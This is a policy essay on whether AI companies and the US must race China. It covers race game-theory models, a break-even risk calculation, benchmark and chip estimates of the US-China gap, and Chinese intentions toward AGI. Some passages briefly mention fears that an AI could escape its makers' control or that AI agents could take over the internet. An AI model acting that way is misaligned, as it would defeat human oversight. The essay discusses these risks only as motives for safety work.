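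So far the two sides have been equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one country to be ahead. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both countries pause if catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they care less about it than about losing, especially when they are nearly level. An assurance game arises between these extremes. In another case, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", the leader prefers to pause but the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Supporters of the national argument have this case in mind, and it is coherent. It arises when the country behind is less worried than the leader about losing control, or has more to gain from taking the risk.

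*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that making the catastrophe worse does not deter anyone. The catastrophe would ruin both countries whichever of them deployed AGI, so each expects the same loss from it whether it goes first or second, and that loss cancels out when the country compares the two options. Tan contrasts the RAND model, in which countries can decide whether to start racing, with this one, in which they are already racing and each takes the other's acceleration as given.

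So the model can't be evidence that the race is exogenous, because Tan assumes that from the start. It does show how little the fear of catastrophe would restrain two countries that both believed the race was exogenous. The model also offers little support to a safety insider. The risk of ruin cancels out only if it is the same for a country that waits as for one that goes first, and in that case the reason to go first is to avoid being dominated, not to make AI safer.

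### Trading safety for speed

Racing is a yes-or-no choice in these games. In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team instead chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works and a 30 per cent chance of disaster for everyone.

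A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* = 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' skill levels are spread evenly between 0 and a number *μ*, so when *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that gives up a little safety slightly raises its chance of winning, which matters more to it the greater the enmity. It also slightly raises the chance of disaster if it wins. In equilibrium these two effects balance, and with *n* teams the chance of disaster is

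1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues give similar formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, the chances of disaster come out like this.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
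| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here, except that adding teams doesn't raise the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

The danger also grows when every team knows how skilled the others are, a result that surprised the researchers. The most skilled team then needs only enough of an advantage to deter the second, so it can be as safe as its lead allows. If the two are almost level, it gives up nearly all its safety. Anthropic wants a long lead over China for the same reason.

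The model is a serious problem for the premise that joining the race does little harm, since a new team usually adds to the danger. It also makes the national argument look partly self-defeating, because insisting that a rival's victory would be a disaster in itself amounts to having a high *e*. But every team in the model has the same values and chooses safety for the same reasons, so the model cannot represent a careful entrant who would behave better than the rest. It also assumes that no team can stay out and that somebody always builds the AI. It therefore shows how a race can erode safety, but not whether there has to be a race.

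Later work changed the result about close races. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. Each can deploy it early, before learning how to limit the risk, or wait. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. In those conditions a clear lead is safer than a close race, as Anthropic hopes. But if the states are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

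That second case ought to worry anyone who wants to hold China back by a year or two. A lead that size over a capable and hostile rival might be the most dangerous kind, because the rival would be desperate but wouldn't give up. In the same model, safer technology can also lead to more reckless use, which cancels some or occasionally all of the benefit.

There is a little evidence that behaviour in a race is endogenous, meaning that competitors react to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified AI race based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Governments may not behave like players in a laboratory game.

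Companies that can react to each other may also benefit from knowing more, contrary to the 2013 result. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets too far ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits. When the risk is low, a race is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. When the risk is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the assurance game.

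In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. A leader that paused and watched its rival catch up might conclude that restraint had failed, even though the rival was about to slow down too. Secrecy threatens this arrangement. If companies can hide what they have built until they release it, one that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Knowing that a rival is close can help these companies keep each other in check, but in the 2013 model it only tempts teams to cut corners, because they choose once and cannot respond.

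### A break-even example

The earlier inequality for when entry helps assumed that somebody would build powerful AI anyway. Without that assumption, a careful company needs five numbers to decide whether to stay in the race. All the values below are invented.

- *p* is the chance that taking part puts the careful company first, here 0.3.
- r_L is the risk of catastrophe if the careful company leads, here 0.10.
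- r_O is the risk if another company leads after the careful one has left, here 0.20.
- r_O′ is the risk if another company leads in the faster race that results from the careful one staying, here 0.22.
- *q* (which stood for something else in the earlier inequality) is the chance that others build the AI anyway.

If the company stays, the risk is

*p* × r_L + (1 − *p*) × r_O′ = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.184.

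If the company leaves, the risk is *q* × r_O. That is 0.19 when *q* = 0.95, which makes staying slightly safer, and 0.17 when *q* = 0.85, which makes leaving safer. The break-even point is *q* = 0.92. Someone can therefore think it very likely that AI is coming anyway, agree that a careful leader would halve the risk, and still conclude that the company should leave.

If the race were completely exogenous, *q* would equal 1 and r_O′ would equal r_O. Staying would then carry a risk of 0.17 and leaving a risk of 0.20. In such a race, staying would be safer whenever the careful company really was safer than its rivals and had any chance of coming first, which is why the assumption is so useful to insiders. The assumption can fail in two ways. The company's departure might prevent the AI from being built, which lowers *q*, or its presence might make everyone hurry, which raises r_O′. Even if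 others are certain to build the AI, leaving is safer when r_O′ is above about 0.243.

*q* depends on who is deciding. For one employee it is so close to 1 that the decision depends only on the other numbers, which the employee also barely affects. For one of several evenly matched companies it is probably still high. It could be much lower for a government that can stop all of its companies, or for several governments acting together. People can easily make the mistake of using a company's *q* to decide what a country should do, which biases the decision towards racing.

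The example treats AI as either built or not built, so a five-year delay has no value unless it changes one of the risks. It also leaves out the benefits of AI, which Amodei would count as a reason not to leave.

Suppose, as many halt advocates more or less do, that nobody can control superintelligence and that all the risks are 0.95. Staying then carries a risk of 0.95 and leaving a risk of 0.95 × *q*, so leaving is safer whenever *q* is below 1. Even a 1 per cent chance that the AI never gets built reduces the risk more than being first does. If the careful company could lower the risk to 0.90 by leading, leaving would still be safer at any *q* below about 0.98.

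## How close Chinese AI is to the frontier

In the break-even example, *q* was the chance that others build powerful AI anyway. For the US government, *q* depends mostly on China. The national version of the argument holds only if China would reach dangerous capability soon after American companies would have, even if those companies stopped and China had no new American models to learn from.

Most published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI are based on how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Both countries are advancing when analysts measure this gap, so it doesn't directly show how fast China would advance alone.

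### The gap in months

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into an index of capability. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. From January 2026 to the spring, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. They trailed by 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

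Analysts often use how far open-weight models trail the frontier to estimate how far Chinese models do, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The estimate is imperfect, since Amazon also has a strong open-weight model, and Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), one of the latest measurements, measures how long after a publicly available closed model first scored as high each major open-weight model's weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which it matched. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's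 Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and counting to that day instead gives a lag of 52 days.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

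CAISI (2026) used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, on a scale where a model has an even chance of solving a task when the two are equal. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by that spring. The American model closest to it in ability was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

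Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about level overall with an American model from December, a lag of six months. Its hacking ability was about level with that of an American model from February, a lag of four months.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier vary widely. CAISI put the gap at eight months, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at 2.2 months, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek's own figures also suggested a gap of about two months.

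Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's tests included an unpublished one that asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100. Those three sets can't show much of a gap, because both models get nearly everything right.

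Developers can also tune a model for public benchmarks, and the questions may turn up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones but 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide for an argument about dangerous capability, since developers can't tune models for them.

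A company's own benchmarks can be very misleading, as they were for Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3's release had "reset the AI race overnight".

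A week later, British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave K3 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never used one to take full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

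Yet K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Their simulation had no active defenders, so the result may overstate what K3 could do against a real company. Still, a model can be dangerous without matching the frontier. If the danger begins at a certain level of ability, a country that is six months behind will reach that level six months later.

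The gap can also look larger or smaller in practical use than on benchmarks. Interconnects, a publication about AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, leaving open models in "perpetual catch-up". A customer with last year's tasks may notice no difference, but harder tasks may require the newest closed model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using data from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Both open and closed models could handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Closed models could also do tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open models reached that level about 4.4 months later.

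The gap also changes as new models are released. In October, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that, according to Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro would cut the open-weight models' deficit on Artificial Analysis's main index from 12 points to 3. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models by 4 December. The comparison therefore went from near parity in late October to a clear American lead six weeks later.

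All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use at first, scored 57 per cent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 21. Unreleased American models could make the real lead longer than the public one, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

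The 2026 evidence suggests an American lead of three to eight months. For hacking, the capability that governments have tested most closely, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the open-weight lag near the upper end of that range. The Decoder reports that the UK institute had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. So China is close enough to make the continuation premise plausible, at least while American companies keep going.

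### Chips and money

The gap in chips is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of the product plans of Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, and its American rival Nvidia. The analysis puts Huawei's total output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That percentage can fall even as Huawei makes more chips, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

This comparison leaves out many chips on both sides. Google and Amazon make their own, and Huawei accounts for only about half of Chinese companies' AI chip sales in China. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress, in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and that another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000. But the Huawei figure is useful for the national argument because it indicates what China could do with its own chips.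 Chinese laboratories currently also train on many American chips, including some that were smuggled and some that they rent in other countries.

Estimates of each country's total compute supply depend on US policy. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, uses projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute projects that the United States will add 31 times as much compute as China that year if there is no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allows large sales of advanced chips. The 31-fold figure may be higher than the 11-fold one partly because it counts only compute added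 in one year, which leaves out China's older stock.

The difference in spending is also large. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years, which is less than Microsoft alone spent in 2025. Comparing four American companies with one Chinese company isn't a fair comparison of the two countries, but China would need many companies spending as much as Alibaba to match those four.

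These inputs seem to imply a longer lead than the benchmarks do. Alexander estimates that having ten times as much compute is worth one to two years, yet the measured lead is three to eight months. Some American compute goes to serving customers, so the difference in training compute may be smaller than the totals suggest. Chinese laboratories have also become good at saving compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, have redesigned the part of a model that relates words to one another so that it needs less computing power and memory. Chinese laboratories also learn from American models through distillation. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap mainly to distillation and evasion of the chip controls, while Chan thinks distillation can't fully explain the quality of Chinese models.

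This disagreement affects how much to expect from tighter controls. If China has stayed close through loopholes, closing them might produce the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. If it has stayed close mainly through better methods, the lead might grow much less. Executives at Chinese laboratories say their labs are short of compute and might fall further behind, which is some evidence for Anthropic's view.

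Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been using data centres abroad to train on chips they could not import. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

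If Moonshot released models half as often, with the same improvement in each, it would fall about six months further behind for every year that American progress continued at its present speed. But the slower pace is one company's reported expectation for a complete loss of access, and the company may find other chips.

Controls may also become less effective over time. Chan argues that they have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but probably sped up China's effort to make its own chips. Chinese products made up 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90 per cent before 2023. Chinese manufacturers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. They still can't buy the machines that print the finest circuits, and Chan thinks a Chinese version is probably years from commercial use.

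Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips long before the controls, and that there is little evidence it will catch up with the United States and its allies. The two views are compatible over the next few years. Alexander writes that China itself expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. An American slowdown of a year or two would therefore fall within the period when the controls are most effective, but one lasting into the late 2030s might outlast it.

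### Slowing down alone

The national argument depends on two claims that are in tension. Its supporters have to say that China is close enough to make a unilateral pause dangerous, but also that democracies have a substantial lead, or soon will, so that racing keeps them safely ahead.

A large lead that depends on compute would give the United States room to slow down without China's agreement, because companies that pause training keep their chips. Even if China caught up with their existing models during the pause, the companies could resume with perhaps ten times as much compute. Pausing would be risky if AI had begun to automate AI research, because a few months' lead might then be worth much more than it is now.

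Alexander makes a narrower case for using some of the lead. He estimates that the safety laws under discussion in the United States, which require companies to test their models and disclose their safety policies, would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training. Later requirements might add another 1 per cent. An American model that could have been 10 times as big as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as big. If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, and the lead in time grows with the logarithm of that advantage, the extra 2 per cent would mean a delay of three to six days. Even if his estimate is five times too low, the rules would delay the United States by less than a month.

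That is a good answer to anyone who says that safety testing would let China win the race. It doesn't show that the United States could pause without losing its lead, and Alexander doesn't claim it could. He accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument and wants export controls to protect the American lead.

*America First* asks whether American companies could slow AI progress worldwide by themselves. If Chinese laboratories make progress by learning from public American models, they may be able to follow closely but not take the lead. A slowdown by American companies might then slow both countries without a treaty.

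A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose China is *G* months behind and can catch up with existing American models at its present pace, since those models would still be there to learn from. Suppose too that dangerous capability lies *D* months beyond today's frontier at the present pace, and that China, with no new American models to follow, would cover this stretch at a fraction *s* of that pace. If American companies stopped today, dangerous capability would arrive later than otherwise by

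*G* + *D*(1/*s* − 1)

months. With *D* set at 12 months, the delays are as follows.

| China's pace beyond the frontier | 3 months behind | 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now (*s* = 1) | 3 months | 8 months |
| Three-quarters (*s* = 0.75) | 7 months | 12 months |
| Half (*s* = 0.5) | 15 months | 20 months |

Analysts have measured only *G*, the present gap in months. If American companies stopped and China could innovate just as fast without their models, the stop would gain three to eight months, and it would be fair to say that others would get there "nearly as soon". If China innovated at half that speed, the stop would gain the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. China would still arrive first if American companies never resumed, so anyone who fears a Chinese lead would want them to stop only until China had nearly caught up, which might take little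 longer than the present gap.

Nobody knows *s* precisely. *America First* calls its argument speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. Some evidence suggests that *s* is not very low. Chan points to original Chinese research that American researchers recognize, and K3.1 Pro was a clear advance even though Moonshot released it after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Losing access to American chips could also slow China, but Washington can restrict chips whether or not American companies stop.

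*America First* also suggests that companies could release new abilities more slowly while still developing them internally. This would give Chinese laboratories less to copy and keep the United States ahead. But slower releases would do little to address the fear that an AI might escape its makers' control before its release, which is one of the main reasons safety insiders want more time.

If the lead is small and China needs little American help, the continuation premise is much stronger. But in that case, several years of very expensive racing have produced a lead of only a few months, which is not long to solve alignment. A supporter of racing can fairly reply that the United States might be behind without the spending. The supporter is then defending racing as a way to avoid losing, and gives up much of the claim that it gains time for safety.

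The insiders answer that the lead is fragile and has to be protected before anyone can use it to slow down. Anthropic says the opportunity to secure a long lead may not last, and that more compute also leads to better algorithms because researchers can run more experiments. The Institute for Progress projections support this worry, since one decision about chip sales could shrink a tenfold advantage to about twofold. Uncertainty in the measurements also supports it, because a government that believed it was eight months ahead and slowed down by six months would lose its lead if it were really only two months ahead.

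This is a strong case for export controls and better security at the laboratories, but a weaker one for training new models as fast as possible, because the government can stop smuggling and restrict remote access to chips while American companies slow down. Waiting three to five years for controls to widen the lead would also be too slow if AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, as Amodei fears.

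## Whether China is trying to build superintelligence first

How fast China would develop AI alone depends on what it wants as well as what it can do. Chinese policy documents and the stated goals of Chinese company leaders are more direct evidence of what it wants than the value of the technology is. Amodei inferred from that value that authoritarian countries would keep developing it.

People who say China is racing may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

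| What "China is racing" can mean | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies are seeking AGI | Founders who name AGI as their goal and put money and researchers into it |
| The state wants to lead in AI generally | Targets, subsidies and chip programmes for AI of every kind |
| The state is backing a push for AGI | Money, chips or institutes that officials set aside for human-level AI |
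| The state wants superintelligence before the United States | A central project with a large share of the country's chips, or leaders who expect superintelligence soon and say they mean to be first |

The continuation premise can hold even if Beijing doesn't care about superintelligence. Chinese companies would carry on after the US stopped as long as they had their own reasons to build powerful AI and Beijing let them.

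The no-halt premise depends much more on the Chinese state than on Chinese companies, because Beijing can restrain them. In 2023 it made the search company Baidu wait months for a licence before releasing its chatbot to the public. A government that wants AI mainly for factories and hospitals would give up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence. The more Beijing wants to be first, the closer the situation comes to a prisoner's dilemma.

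### What Chinese companies want

The evidence is strongest for the companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI". When DeepSeek raised about $7 billion in its first outside funding round, Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, nearly half the total, according to the South China Morning Post. Many people had expected a state chip fund to lead the round. The newspaper's source said Liang had repeatedly told investors that he was still committed to AGI.

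In July 2026, a purported transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with those investors began to circulate online, and The Low Down published parts of it in English. Bloomberg had not verified the posts about it, Fortune (2026) reported, but Liang was frustrated enough by them to suspend his next fundraising round. The newspaper's report came out before the leak, so the evidence that he wants AGI doesn't depend on the transcript.

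If the transcript is genuine, Liang wants AGI but is not trying to beat anyone to it. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he calls AGI his "main quest" and plans to spend the vast majority of DeepSeek's resources on it, but does not sound as if he is racing against time. He expects America to keep its lead in capability for now while China makes AI cheap. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting. One would not expect a long discussion of them there, but a safety insider could fairly say that Liang is just the kind of developer they don't want in the lead.

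Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "primary objective" in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In a speech in Hangzhou that September, he said that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, which would create "super scientists" and "super engineers". Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* summarizes the three stages he expected on the way there. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), written by someone who watched the speech, describes it as surprising because the heads of big Chinese technology companies rarely talked about AI surpassing people.

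Wu also runs Alibaba's cloud business, so he has an obvious reason to predict enormous demand for computing power. He told the same audience that a "Super AI Cloud" would be the next generation of computer. Alibaba's large investment plan is some evidence that he means what he says, though a cloud company would need new data centres even if AGI were never built.

Other company leaders disagree with one another. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", while Baidu's Robin Li has said that the most powerful AI is still far from it. By late 2026, more of them were discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's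 impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. But he told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that these firms see themselves as "fast followers" who can build on the hard work American laboratories are doing on alignment and security. That plan doesn't require them to arrive first, and it would leave them badly prepared if they ever found themselves in the lead.

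### What Beijing's plans say about AGI

The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, makes a detailed case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that the Chinese state is seeking AGI too. The case begins with the national AI plan of 2017, which listed theory for "general" AI models among its research goals. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute to build agents with people's core cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to pool compute, pay for research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai named several subfields for its own programme.

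That same month, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Many analysts took this as proof that Beijing cares about applications rather than AGI. Jamestown thinks the two goals complement each other, because widespread use brings growth and political legitimacy while frontier research leads towards an AGI that the party controls.

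Local governments in China are plainly paying for research that they call AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such efforts in Wuhan, where developers hope that AI will become general by learning from the whole range of human activity in the city.

The national evidence is weaker. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term when he addressed the Politburo on AI in 2018. The passages it quotes from the AI+ plan concern scientific models, AI agents and companies built around AI, which it calls only "AGI-adjacent". It also counts a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, but in the passages it quotes, officials discussed using general large models to modernize factories. A government that wants to lead in AI could say and do all of this without expecting AI to match people at most cognitive work.

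The Chinese term that Jamestown translates as AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". CSET's translation of another Chinese text uses that wording because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. The Politburo used the term in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The party newspaper People's Daily later explained it as AI that can do many tasks instead of one, and said it was still in its early stages.

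The ambiguity matters most for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing published in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, translates one line as a call to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". She notes that the planners mention "general-purpose large models" separately in the next sentence, so they probably did mean AGI this time. Johanna Costigan, a specialist writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), translates the same term as "general-purpose AI" and calls Beijing's signals on AGI "tellingly sparse". She adds that officials left AGI out of the government's 2026 work report, which suggests they consider it a longer-term goal.

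Qian's reading of the term is persuasive, but Costigan is right that the line matters little. Under either translation, it only encourages people to "explore" pathways, and a government that meant to win a race to AGI within a few years would probably do more than that.

The same plan is much better evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI generally. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, and finds military metaphors and talk of winning "the strategic initiative". Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, lists national computing hubs, state purchases of computing power and a proposal to explore "ultra-large" clusters of chips. VandeHei (2026) reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* that the government also wants AI in use across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030.

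Some of these measures would also help an AGI project, but that doesn't make them part of one. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the national computing network as a way to send work to underused data centres, so that China gets more out of the chips it already has.

Military interest is a further reason to suspect that Beijing wants more than economic growth. MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*, a podcast from a German research institute, notes that military AI could change the global balance of power and that the party has noticed this. At the April 2025 session, Xi called for a nationwide mobilization to make China self-reliant in AI. But an army can want better drones and cyberattacks without believing in superintelligence. Washington also uses similar language about its own aims, and Chorzempa quotes its goal of "unquestioned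 and unchallenged global technological dominance".

### The case that Beijing has other priorities

Kyle Chan, whose testimony to Congress covered Chinese chips, thinks China is competing for things other than superintelligence. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes races to make models efficient, to get people around the world to adopt them, and to build AI into cars, phones and robots. The chip shortage and government policy both push companies in this direction. He treats Liang and Wu as exceptions because they talk about AGI at all.

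Chan's most useful evidence is that when Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government racing to build superintelligence in the next two years would probably buy as many as it could.

A believer in the race can answer that China was preparing for a longer contest, in which dependence on American chips would be a serious weakness. The import limits may also have hindered China's best laboratories less than it appears. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says that frontier training in China still relied largely on foreign hardware that companies reached through partners abroad. The limits are therefore better evidence against a sprint than against a long race.

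ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the wider dispute as a debate between two invented characters in early 2025. The "Believer" thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and the "Skeptic" doubts it.

The Believer notes that after DeepSeek's sudden success, Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Skeptic replies that makers of hardware and cars got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the premier promised AI-enabled phones and computers in his next annual report, not AGI. When the Believer cites the Bank of China's plan to put 1 trillion yuan into AI over five years, the Skeptic answers that this is only $28 billion a year, that it must also cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that cautious state bankers will allocate it.

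Their sharpest disagreement is over chips. At the time, no Chinese developer was building a cluster of 100,000 chips, as American companies were. The Believer blames export controls. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them among small data centres that often stood idle. In the Skeptic's view, China had too few people who believed in AGI strongly enough to bring the chips together.

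That argument is useful because it looks at what China did with resources it already had, but there is another explanation for the scattered chips. Schaefer writes that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. If so, the waste may be due more to poor coordination than to disbelief in AGI. The new Five-Year Plan gives the central government more control over where data centres go, which could fix that problem whatever Beijing's goal is.

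ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, no central project to build it, and an enormous funding gap between Chinese and American laboratories. It thought the Believer's best point was the momentum that followed DeepSeek's success. It also objected to the question itself, because China does not have a single aim when founders dream of AGI, investors waver and officials want practical results.

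### What changed in 2026

ChinaTalk also said it might revise its view if the government or major investors radically concentrated resources while changing their public tone. By late 2026, the tone had changed more than the allocation of resources.

Yu Xiaohui heads a state research academy for information technology. His May article in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, says AI is moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026) also claims that leading Chinese teams can often catch up with a key technology, or overtake it, within one or two generations of models. Although this sounds like a race, the "commanding heights" that Yu says the party wants to seize are in industrial applications.

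In mid-November, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

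Other official publications had already published similar views. In February, the state newspaper China Daily carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose headline continues "Better slow than sorry". In July, Wen (2026) argued in the *Qiushi* commentary *让技术永远成为人的工具* that technology must always remain a tool of people, and quoted Xi's remark that month that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was becoming more evident.

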